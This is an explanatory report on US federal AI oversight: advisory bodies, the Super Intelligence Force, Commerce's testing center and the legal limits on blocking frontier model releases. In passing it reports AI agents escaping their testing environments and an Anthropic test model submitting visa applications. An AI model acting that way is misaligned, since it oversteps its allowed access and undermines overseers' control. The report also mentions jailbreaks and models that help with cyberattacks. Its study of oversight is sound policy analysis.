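# Federal AI oversight bodies in the United States and whether they can block model releases

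## What a power to block a model release consists of

The United States has no single regulator for artificial intelligence. Congressional committees hold hearings on it, White House task forces coordinate policy, a testing center in the Commerce Department examines new models, and several agencies apply older laws that also cover AI products. Most of these bodies can study a model, question its maker or publish advice, but keeping a model off the market takes a different kind of power. This matters mainly for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which a few companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build.

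The power to block a model release became central to federal policy in spring 2026, after Anthropic built Mythos, a model that could find and exploit flaws in software. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) recounts that the company gave Mythos only to a select group of private organizations and, after negotiations with the White House, to the federal government. The AI Security Institute, a British government testing body, found that Mythos could run a 32-step attack on a corporate network with some reliability, work that would take people about 20 hours. In May, Kevin Hassett, director of the president's National Economic Council, said that future models with such abilities should be "released to the wild after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (quoted by Encode, an AI policy group). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a new drug off the market until it approves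 the drug.

### The stages of release

Companies give people access to a model in stages, so a rule about "release" must define when release begins. The most useful definition is broad and counts a model as released when the company makes it available to anyone outside the company.

Using a model inside the company that built it does not count as releasing it, so a rule about release does not cover that use. Staff test a new model, write code with it and use it to help build the next one before anyone outside the company has access. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, describes a plan from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, that would make developers tell the federal government about this internal use.

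Many companies give trusted partner organizations access to a model before everyone else. Writers disagree over whether this counts as a release. Ball and Frazier write that Anthropic "opted not to release" Mythos, although outside organizations were already using it. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, uses the term more broadly. It offers the government up to 30 days with a model before the developer's trusted partners receive it, and calls giving the model to those partners a "release." The broader definition makes for a better law because partners can misuse a model or lose control of their accounts, and a company could escape a narrower rule by calling its customers partners.

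Most people can use a frontier model only once the company sells access to it over the internet. The model runs on servers that the company controls, and customers send it requests through an app or a software interface. Since the model never leaves those servers, the company can cut customers off at any time. Two closely related models can be at different stages of release in the same week. In June 2026, Anthropic had released its Fable 5 model widely but kept the more advanced Mythos 5 under tight limits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026).

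Some developers publish a model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up. Anyone with enough computing power can then run a private copy (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so a government that wants to prevent its spread has to act before publication.

### A working test for a release gate

A release gate is a legal rule that bars a company from releasing a model until a government body approves it or a waiting period passes without objection. The term has no settled legal meaning. The five requirements below are a working test that no court or agency has adopted.

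1. The law covers this developer and this model. A rule for federal contractors, for example, would miss a company that sells nothing to the government.
2. The developer must submit the model for review, whether or not it wants one.
3. A named official decides, and follows a standard that the law states.
4. Release is unlawful until that official approves it or a deadline passes without an objection.
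5. A court will enforce the rule and penalize a company that releases the model anyway.

Most of these requirements close off ways around the rule. The stated standard instead protects the developer, because a judge can hardly tell whether an official has decided lawfully if the law doesn't specify what the official was supposed to decide. Even supporters of a blocking power worry about how officials would use it. In a June 2026 essay quoted by Rozenshtein, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessment shows to "present unacceptable risks", but he also asked for safeguards against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions.

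Third Way, a center-left think tank, lists similar features in its case for mandatory vetting. Its proposal would cover any lab that wants to release a frontier model in the United States, judged by the amount of training and the model's capability, and would require an independent evaluation before launch. Any decision to block a model would have to be time-bound and reversible. This would still be a power to block releases, since the lab could not release the model while the decision was in force.

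Mandatory testing does not by itself give the government power to block a release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, examined a proposed framework centered on a mandatory evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing center. CAISI could not block deployment, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute concluded that the requirement would constrain developers only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. More staff would let CAISI finish more evaluations but would not give it the power to block a release. The deadline is a smaller problem, because a waiting period that ends in automatic permission can still be used to stop a release if an official may object before it runs out.

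### Arrangements that resemble a gate

News coverage often uses "vetting" or "oversight" to describe federal actions that differ in what they require a company to do and in whether they can prevent a model's first release.

| Arrangement | What the developer must do | Can it prevent a first release? |
|---|---|---|
| Release gate | Submit the model and wait | Yes |
| Mandatory testing without a veto | Submit the model | No, though it can cause a delay |
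| Reporting duty | Hand over information | No |
| Voluntary testing | Nothing | No |
| Advice | Nothing | No |
| Stop order | Withdraw or restrict a released model | No, it comes afterward |
| Informal pressure | Nothing in law | Only if the company gives in |

Advice and outreach leave a company free to release its model. An example is the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that President Trump put under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in October 2026. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the task force's audience as consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. The review under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary testing. A developer may give a model to the government early, but it breaks no law by declining.

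A reporting duty is legally binding, but once a company has given the government the required information, it can release its model immediately. The Biden administration imposed such a duty when it required model makers to give information to the Commerce Department, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes.

Stop orders are the closest to a gate in effect, and people most often confuse the two. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Kahn (2026) reports that the company had to disable both models. The order applied to two models already in use and put no duty on any other developer, which distinguishes it from a gate, even though it took the form of a license requirement. A House bill of July 2026 would write a power of this kind into law. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia,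 2026) describes that power as authority to shut down or restrict risky models.

Under a gate, the company has to wait for the government before releasing a model, whereas under a stop order the government has to notice a problem, find a legal basis and act while customers are already using the model. A stop order may be enough for a model that runs on the company's servers, because the company can switch it off within hours, but it comes too late for a model whose weights have been published.

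Informal pressure is harder to identify. According to David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, as relayed by Rozenshtein, the administration first asked Anthropic to fix a weakness in Fable's safeguards or pull the model, and Anthropic refused. That request had no legal force, but the export order that followed did, and other companies could infer that refusing a request may lead to an order. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argued in August 2026 that these events had turned the voluntary framework into "an emerging system of de facto licensing". A de facto gate exists when companies treat a voluntary arrangement as binding because refusing would hurt them. It depends on what they expect the government to do next, so it can appear or fade without any change in the law.

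### Where the power would have to come from

A federal agency has only the powers that Congress gives it in a law called an enabling statute. Congress decides what companies must do and which agency will enforce it. The agency then writes rules and decides individual cases. A company that thinks the agency has exceeded its powers can sue, and a judge compares the agency's actions with what the statute allows. In June, for instance, the Commerce Department most likely relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. That law lets the department tell a company privately that a particular export now needs a license.

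Setting up a body to test models does not by itself give anyone the right to act on the results. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, treats testing and legal authority as separate problems and wants Congress to solve both. He argues that if the agency lacks legal authority, the government will resort to poorly suited emergency tools, and that if the government has authority but no credible evaluator, its restrictions will not be based on tested findings.

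A president can act without waiting for Congress by signing an executive order, a written instruction to the executive branch. An order can bind private companies, but it has legal effect only if it draws on the president's own constitutional powers or on a power that Congress has delegated (Richards, 2021, *Executive Orders*). In April 2020, President Trump used an order to keep meat and poultry plants running during the pandemic. Its legal force came from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president prioritize contracts and allocate materials for national defense.

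The leading case on presidential action without a statute is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, the steelworkers' union called a national strike. President Harry Truman believed a stoppage would endanger the supply of weapons, and a few hours before the strike he ordered the secretary of commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The companies obeyed under protest and sued. The government admitted that no statute authorized the seizure but argued that the president's constitutional powers, taken together, were enough in an emergency.

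The Court ruled against Truman. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that such a power had to come from a statute or the Constitution, and he found it in neither. He also objected that the order was written like a statute, because it gave reasons for a policy, laid down rules of conduct and authorized an official to issue further regulations.

An executive order that created a license for AI models would have the same structure. It would declare some models dangerous, forbid companies to release them without permission and direct an agency to work out the details. The American Constitution Society (2025), a legal organization, states the general rule that an order is a legislative act if it creates an obligation or penalty that no existing statute or constitutional power of the president authorizes, and legislation belongs to Congress.

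The parallel with steel is not perfect. Later courts have relied less on Black's opinion than on a concurrence by Justice Robert Jackson, who sorted presidential actions by their relation to Congress. A president's power is strongest when Congress has authorized the action and weakest when the action goes against Congress's will. The "zone of twilight" in between covers cases where Congress has said nothing, and Jackson thought events might matter more than legal theory there. Truman's seizure fell into the weakest category because Congress had considered seizures as a way to end labor disputes in 1947 and had chosen other methods. Congress has neither granted nor refused the power to license AI models, so a president who claimed it after a serious cyberattack would probably argue that the case fell in the zone of twilight, and might even win an initial ruling. But no statute would set a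 penalty for releasing a model without a license, and the next president could revoke the order, as Trump did with Biden's main order on AI on his first day back in office.

The other option is to find the power in an old statute. Ball and Frazier reviewed the likely candidates in May 2026 and thought courts would quickly reject most of them. They took the Defense Production Act more seriously, but its main powers concern contracts, production incentives and gathering information about industry. Wilson Sonsini's lawyers read the president's power to demand information more broadly, but even on their reading, a company would have to report information and could still release its model.

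Courts have also become less willing to find large powers in generally worded laws. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided in February 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three that a 1977 emergency-powers law did not allow the president to impose tariffs, as he had claimed. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote, in a passage quoted by Lawfare, that the president "must identify clear congressional authorization" for so broad a power. Tariffs are a special case because the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, and judges may review a security measure less strictly. A company challenging a licensing order would still cite the ruling prominently.

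As of early December 2026, no federal body has a general statutory power to approve AI models before their release. Executive Order 14409 expressly states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that senators were negotiating over a power to block unsafe models in September. Congress has not enacted one. The government has nonetheless forced one company, Anthropic, to withdraw two models already in use, and kept the restriction in place for 18 days.

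## Advisory committees, task forces and congressional committees

A president or an agency head can set up a committee within weeks, because a group that only advises or coordinates needs no new regulatory statute. Congress has created an AI advisory committee and an AI commission, and the House of Representatives has run an AI task force. In October 2026 President Trump added the Super Intelligence Force, whose leaders include some of the most senior officials in the government. None of these bodies can block a model release on its own authority. The reasons differ, and anyone who wanted to turn one of these bodies into a regulator would have to address the reasons that apply to it.

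### The rules for advisory committees

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 covers most groups that bring in outsiders to advise the president or an agency, whether they are called committees, councils or task forces. Congress worried that such groups had multiplied and that private interests could use them to shape policy out of public view, so much of the Act concerns openness.

Before it meets, an advisory committee must file a charter that states its purpose, the official it reports to, its expected cost and its end date. Its members must be "fairly balanced" in their points of view. The committee announces its meetings in advance, lets the public attend and keeps minutes, but it may close a session for reasons such as discussing classified information. A federal employee attends every meeting and can adjourn it. The committee expires after two years unless the government renews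 it or Congress has set a different term.

The Act exempts groups whose members are all federal officers or employees. In *In re Cheney* (2005), a dispute over Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that a group keeps this exemption when outsiders join its discussions, as long as they have no vote or veto over its decisions.

Unless a statute or a presidential directive provides otherwise, a committee under the Federal Advisory Committee Act only advises, and the president or a federal officer decides whether to act on its advice. A president who wanted a committee to regulate companies would be bound by the limits on presidential power set in *Youngstown*. The committee's outside members could also be an obstacle. The Supreme Court held in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) that anyone who exercises significant authority under federal law must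 be an officer appointed as the Constitution prescribes, and outside experts who attend a few meetings a year are usually not officers.

The defendant in a suit under the Federal Advisory Committee Act is the government, so a committee could not use the Act against an AI company. In October 2020, a federal judge found that a presidential commission on policing had broken the Act, partly because all its members came from law enforcement, and ordered it to stop work until it complied. An AI company could bring a similar suit over a committee stacked with its rivals.

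Advisory bodies are also easy to shut down. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees. One of them, the Cyber Safety Review Board, was investigating how Chinese hackers had broken into American phone companies.

### The National AI Advisory Committee and the president's science council

Congress created the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC) by statute in January 2021 (15 U.S.C. 9414). The secretary of commerce appoints its members from universities, companies, civil society groups and federal laboratories. Congress exempted it from the two-year expiry that applies to most federal advisory committees.

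The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC) can only advise. In a draft report for the incoming Trump administration, it described its mandate as guidance on subjects such as American competitiveness in AI, the workforce, and measures for governance and accountability (NAIAC, 2025). An earlier summary of its work listed two annual reports, the first of which proposed 14 objectives and 24 actions for the White House (NAIAC, 2024). A subcommittee studied how police use AI. The statute does not require developers to show the committee their models, and no official has to act on its recommendations.

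Each president since George H. W. Bush has set up a version of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), and Trump launched the current one in January 2025. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Launches PCAST to Restore American Leadership* (2025), its members come from academia, industry and government.

The council matters here because the Super Intelligence Force has asked it for a report on the risks of AI. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, lists the three areas that the report will cover:

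- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure
- biosecurity and "dual-use" applications, meaning those that can serve both peaceful and harmful ends
- "model control and accountability"

The third area is the most closely related to who may release a model, but its label is too vague to tell whether the council will consider an approval system.

Since the council has outside members, it must normally discuss and adopt its reports in public, though smaller working groups can prepare drafts in private. PCAST's *Meeting Minutes* (2024) record that in April 2024, under President Biden, the council met over a livestream to consider approving a report on the use of AI in research. The public will probably still see more of the council's work on the risk report than of the Force's deliberations, because the Force's known members are all federal officials and the exemption appears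 to cover it.

If the council concluded that a model was too dangerous to release, the developer would have no duty to wait. The president could still use the finding to ask Congress for a new power, and an agency that already had a suitable power could cite it in court as evidence that its decision was reasonable. The council's membership would matter in court, because a company challenging the decision would point out any member whose business competed with its own.

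### Temporary commissions

Congress can create a temporary commission by statute, with its own staff, budget and closing date, when it wants a longer study than a part-time committee can manage. It did this for AI in August 2018, when the annual defense authorization law established the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. The leaders of six congressional committees chose 12 of the 15 commissioners, the secretary of defense chose two and the secretary of commerce chose one. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission.

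The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence studied how the United States could develop and use AI for national security. At first it worked largely in private. After the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, sued, a federal judge ruled in June 2020 that the Federal Advisory Committee Act applied to the commission and that it had to open its meetings. The commission published a final report of more than 700 pages in March 2021 and shut down that October.

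Congress wrote several of the commission's proposals into later defense laws, which is about as much influence as such a body can expect. Congress was free to ignore the rest. For example, the commission proposed a national academy to train technologists for government service, but Congress had not created one by the time the commission closed.

A commission like this could study whether the country needs a release gate, and might draft the bill to create one. It would be poorly suited to serve as the gate, because companies would keep building new models after it shut down. Regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) are also called commissions, but they are permanent, and Congress has given them powers to enforce the law.

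### How the Super Intelligence Force came into being

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force in a Truth Social post on October 4, 2026. The post described a body "tasked with coordinating the effort of the Federal Government" to keep the country ahead in AI (ABC News, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*, 2026). It answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Stan (2026) writes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that it has "no statutory authority, no budget and no place in government". Trump did not say what powers it would have (The News International, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, 2026).

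Five days earlier, Trump had signed an executive order, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", which mainly concerns terminology and did not establish the Force. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence", and federal agencies now have to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" wherever the law allows. The order keeps the existing statutory definition of AI for the time being and gives the president's science adviser 60 days to send Congress wording for a new one, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*.

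Press accounts of the Force's launch and first meeting mention the post and a charter, but no order or statute creating the Force. The Force adopted the charter at its first official meeting, on October 15. Gold reports that this started a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle AI. Counted from that day, the period ends on February 12, 2027. A charter can assign a chair and other roles, but it cannot give the Force's members new authority over private companies.

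The task force is also limited in practice by its lack of a budget. Annual spending laws have long barred agencies from pooling their money to finance an interagency group that Congress has not approved, so the task force has to rely on staff its members' agencies can spare.

### Who sits on the Force, and what they have done

Press reports from October name seven officials, and there may be others. Trump picked four of them as leaders. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) adds Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, runs a working group with Clayton. Each official's power over a developer depends on their regular job.

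| Official | Regular job | Power over a private AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton (chair) | Director of national intelligence | None; coordinates the intelligence agencies |
| Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the FTC | The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices |
| Emil Michael (a vice chair) | Pentagon undersecretary for research and engineering | Influence over what the military funds and buys |
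| Scott Kupor | Director of the Office of Personnel Management | None; manages federal hiring |
| JD Vance | Vice president | None |
| Scott Bessent | Treasury secretary | Financial sanctions, and the chair of the committee that reviews foreign investment |
| Sean Cairncross | National cyber director | None; advises on and coordinates cyber policy |

Kupor has a role because the government is short of technical staff. Executive Order 14409, which set up the voluntary review of new models, also directed his office to expand hiring of cybersecurity specialists through the United States Tech Force program.

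The Force commissioned the risk report at its first meeting and discussed no new laws or rules, according to a White House account relayed in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Michael will build a system for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and "jailbreaks" (ways of getting around a model's safeguards). These warnings could help officials respond faster, but like any reporting duty, they would not delay a release.

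Clayton and Cairncross's working group deals with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pledge from September 2026. Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk signed it. Microsoft and Amazon attended the event but declined to sign. Trump has called the accord "morally binding", and it contains no penalties or timeline. The FTC might treat a company's breach of a specific public promise as deception, but the legal force would come from the FTC's own statute.

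The Force has also begun to put pressure on companies. Its first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. That week, the Force's leaders told AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". The companies had reason to take notice even without a named penalty, because Ferguson had already opened an FTC investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, over AI agents that escaped their testing environments. A company that displeases the Force may therefore also displease the head of an agency that is investigating it.

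### Whether the president could let the Force approve releases

The president could order every department to consult the Force before acting on a frontier model, and to follow its recommendation where the law allows. Presidents routinely direct their subordinates this way. The order would bind the departments but not developers. A company that never contacted the Force would break no law, so the government would have no grounds to sue it.

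The president could also delegate a power that Congress has given to him. Under 3 U.S.C. 301, he can assign such a power to the head of a department or agency, or to another official there whose post requires Senate confirmation. Clayton qualifies as director of national intelligence. He could receive only powers the president has, and those do not include a general power to license AI models.

Congress often gives a power to a particular officer or agency rather than to the president. Lawyers disagree about how far the president may then dictate the decision, but that officer or agency still has to issue it and defend it in court. It therefore matters whose signature the Force would need.

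Among the known members, Ferguson has the most relevant agency, the FTC. It can ask a court for an injunction against a company that is breaking the law or is about to, in principle even before a release. Ferguson could not seek one alone, because the commission acts by vote. The FTC's lawyers would have to persuade a judge that releasing the model would probably be an unfair or deceptive practice. That is hard to show for a model that no customer has used, unless the company has made safety claims that testing contradicts. An injunction would also cover only one company and one model, and other developers would have no duty to submit theirs.

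Treasury Secretary Bessent's powers are less suited to blocking a model release. Financial sanctions generally require a foreign threat and some foreign interest in the property or transaction, and an American company selling an American model to American customers may involve neither. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States can hold up a deal, but it has no authority over an ordinary product launch. It does show that an interagency body can have blocking power if Congress grants it by statute.

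None of the seven officials runs the Commerce Department, which houses CAISSI, the government's AI testing center, and issued the June export order against Anthropic before the Force existed. To restrict a model quickly, the Force would probably have to ask Commerce to use its export powers again. The Force could help with coordination, such as by making sure that intelligence about a dangerous model reached Commerce in time.

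Clayton seems to accept that any larger role for the Force would need new law. Before the first meeting, he told the *Wall Street Journal*, as summarized by The News International, that the Force would review current law and explore what steps Congress might take. He expected oversight to develop through discussion, and compared it to the risk models that financial firms worked out with the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which he once chaired. The comparison overstates the Force's power, because both regulators could penalize a bank or broker that stopped cooperating. He also said that "the risk of not being first is high", which suggests he would not be eager to delay American models.

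### What congressional committees can do

The House and the Senate each create their own committees, which include members of both parties. Permanent committees cover fixed subjects such as commerce, science or the armed forces. Either chamber can also add a temporary group for a single topic. House leaders appointed such a group in February 2024, a task force on AI with 12 members from each party. It finished its work that December by publishing a report with 89 recommendations.

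Hearings are the committees' most visible tool. In January 2026 the House Science Committee (2026) held one on the White House's AI Action Plan. Most witnesses come voluntarily. Members can question officials and executives in public, and a chief executive may change a release plan to avoid public embarrassment.

If a witness refuses to cooperate, a committee can usually issue a subpoena, a legal demand for testimony or documents. The Supreme Court accepted this power in *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927) because Congress needs information to legislate. A committee could therefore demand a developer's safety tests for an unreleased model. The subpoena would require the company to produce the test results, but would not require it to postpone the launch during a legal dispute over them.

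Defying a valid congressional subpoena can be a crime. The committee that issued it asks its full chamber to hold the witness in contempt. If the chamber agrees, it refers the matter to the federal prosecutor in Washington, but the Justice Department, which employs the prosecutor, can decline to bring the case. A conviction can bring up to a year in jail. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, served four months in 2024 for defying a House committee. The Senate can instead ask a court to order a private witness to comply. Each chamber can also arrest people itself, though neither has done so since the 1930s. These penalties apply only to refusing to give information, so a company that hands over every document no longer faces them.

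Control of the budget gives Congress more influence over agencies. The appropriations committees draft the bills that fund agencies, and can propose more money for testing models or a ban on spending for a particular program. Such a ban binds the agency only once it becomes law, which happens when both chambers pass the bill and the president signs it or Congress overrides a veto.

### Why a committee vote cannot bind a company

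From the 1930s onward, Congress wrote "legislative vetoes" into many statutes. Typically, a law gave an agency some power but let one chamber, or sometimes a single committee, cancel the agency's decisions by a vote. The Supreme Court ended the practice in *INS v. Chadha* (1983).

Jagdish Chadha was born in Kenya and came to the United States on a student visa, which expired in 1972. An immigration judge found that deportation would cause him extreme hardship and allowed him to stay. The immigration statute let either chamber of Congress overrule such a decision, and in December 1975 the House did so for Chadha and five other people. It did not send the resolution to the Senate or the president.

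The Court ruled 7–2 for Chadha. Chief Justice Warren Burger reasoned that the House's vote was a legislative act because it had the effect of "altering the legal rights, duties, and relations of persons" outside Congress. The Constitution requires both chambers to pass such acts and then present them to the president. Justice Byron White dissented, arguing that Congress needed the legislative veto to control the agencies it had given so much power, and that the ruling undermined nearly 200 statutes.

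A House committee's vote to forbid a model's release would be invalid for the same reason, and more clearly so, since a committee is only part of one chamber. The vote would take away the company's legal right to release the model. Congress could not fix this by passing a statute that let a committee object to releases within 30 days, because that would be a legislative veto, which is unconstitutional under *Chadha*.

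Congress can impose a waiting period by statute. The Arms Export Control Act, for example, requires the president to notify Congress of large weapons sales and wait a set period before they go ahead. During that time, Congress can block a sale only by passing a joint resolution, which needs the president's signature or enough votes in both chambers to override his veto. A similar law for AI could require developers to notify Congress and hold a model back for a fixed period. The statute itself would impose that delay, and extending it would take another act of Congress.

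### The bodies against the five-part test

The table shows which of the five requirements of a release gate each body met in early December 2026, except for the National Security Commission on AI, which closed in 2021.

| Body | Does a law cover the developer and model? | Must the developer submit the model? | Does a named official decide by a legal standard? | Is release unlawful until approval or a deadline? | Can a court penalize an early release? |
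|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Advisory Committee | No | No | No, it advises | No | No |
| President's science council | No | No | No, it advises | No | No |
| National Security Commission on AI | No | No | No, it reported to the president and Congress | No | No |
| Super Intelligence Force | No | No | No, it coordinates | No | No |
| Congressional committee | No, though a subpoena can reach a developer | No, though it may have to hand over documents | No | No | No, only defiance of a subpoena |

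## Voluntary testing and review before release

Federal employees examine some frontier models before public release under two voluntary arrangements. The older one is a set of agreements between AI developers and CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing center. The newer one is the review under Executive Order 14409, which relies on the National Security Agency (NSA), the part of the Pentagon that intercepts foreign communications and protects classified networks. Through both, the government can learn early what a model can do, but neither gives an official the power to block its release.

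### From voluntary commitments to a testing center

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary AI commitments from seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The companies promised to test new models before release, partly with outside experts, for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. They also promised to share information about risks with governments and each other. The promises covered only models more powerful than those already on the market. Each company chose its own testers and judged whether the results were good enough.

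The government had no office for testing frontier models at that point. Vice President Kamala Harris announced one, the US AI Safety Institute, on November 1, 2023, two days after Biden signed his main order on AI. The Commerce Department placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that maintains the country's measurement standards. Leading companies agreed to share details of their models with the institute and to follow the administration's guidelines on testing, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

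The institute announced its first formal agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 (MeriTalk, *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*). The institute and its British counterpart also tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet together. EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute* describes this as the first joint evaluation by the two governments.

The Trump administration kept the institute but has renamed it twice. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and NIST (2025) told its staff and advisers that the center would stay where it was. At an awards ceremony a few days earlier, Lutnick had said he wanted companies to have a place to ask "Is this a safe model?", but he added that "we're not going to regulate it", as quoted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards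 and Innovation*. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes a reaction that welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission" despite the new name.

In autumn 2026, Trump had federal agencies replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence", and by October 12 the center had its second new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

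### The center's legal footing

NIST is a non-regulatory agency whose main statute authorizes it to develop measurement methods and help industry write voluntary standards (15 U.S.C. 272). A law that took effect in January 2021 extended this work to AI and required NIST to produce a voluntary risk management framework (15 U.S.C. 278h-1). A company can legally ignore NIST's guidance unless another statute or a contract makes it binding.

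The center's position is weaker than NIST's because Congress has not written its duties into law. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that nobody in the government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to the center. The commerce secretary could rename and redirect it without asking Congress, and a later secretary could close it in the same way. A House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would establish the center in law. That would make it harder to abolish but would not by itself let it block a release.

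The center's mission, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, includes several kinds of work:

- helping industry develop voluntary standards and guidelines for security
- signing voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of their models
- assessing foreign models, including for hidden backdoors
- representing the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology

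The center's evaluations focus on risks that testers can demonstrate, such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. Approving models is not one of its listed tasks. It would need a different mission and new legal powers before it could decide whether a model can be released.

### What the agreements allow

In May 2026 the center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had already renegotiated its earlier agreements to match the Trump administration's priorities. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements allow government staff to evaluate models before public release and continue testing them afterward. By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

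Developers often give the center a version of a model with weakened safeguards or none. Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests. Weakening or removing them lets testers see what the model could do for someone who found a way around them, which testers might not see through an ordinary customer account. Specialists from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of federal experts on AI and national security, and some testing can take place on classified systems.

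After a test, the center tells the developer what it found. NIST states that the agreements help drive "voluntary product improvements", so the developer decides whether to fix a problem, delay the launch or do nothing. A contract could in principle require a company to hold a model back until the center had finished, and the government could sue if the company broke that promise. NIST's description does not mention such a term, and a company could refuse to sign a contract that included one.

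Outsiders cannot easily check the details. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, gave NIST access to major new models before and after release but did not provide for public transparency about the tests. In May 2026, according to Transformer, the Commerce Department took down a section of its website about the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI without explanation.

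### What the center has found

The center's recent public evaluations mostly concern Chinese open-weight models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), published on May 1, is one of the most detailed. It tested the model on nine benchmarks in five fields and compared it with American models. The table gives some of the results.

| Test | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
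|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimated from a sample) |
| Rewriting software in another programming language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Advanced science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Overall rating | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

The overall rating comes from a method that psychologists developed for exams. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. Every model *i* has an ability θᵢ and every task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

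pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. The center chose the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the recorded results, then converted the abilities into points. A lead of 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's lead of 460 points over DeepSeek V4 Pro means more than ten times the odds.

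DeepSeek's own figures suggested that its model matched American models released about two months earlier. The center put the gap at about eight months. It had committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick tests that made the model look weak. Some of the tasks were not public, so DeepSeek could not have trained on them. Officials would have little reason to trust a developer's account of its own model without a check like this.

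Testing an open-weight model after publication does nothing to contain it. The Chinese company Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, and the center completed its assessment on July 8. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and that its hacking ability resembled that of Opus 4.6, which was then about four months old. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping to build tools for cyberattacks. By the time the assessment was public, the model had been available to download worldwide for a month.

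A joint American and British test of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, produced a similar warning in July. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations, according to a passage Representative Ro Khanna (2026) quoted in a letter to Lutnick.

### Money, leadership and independence

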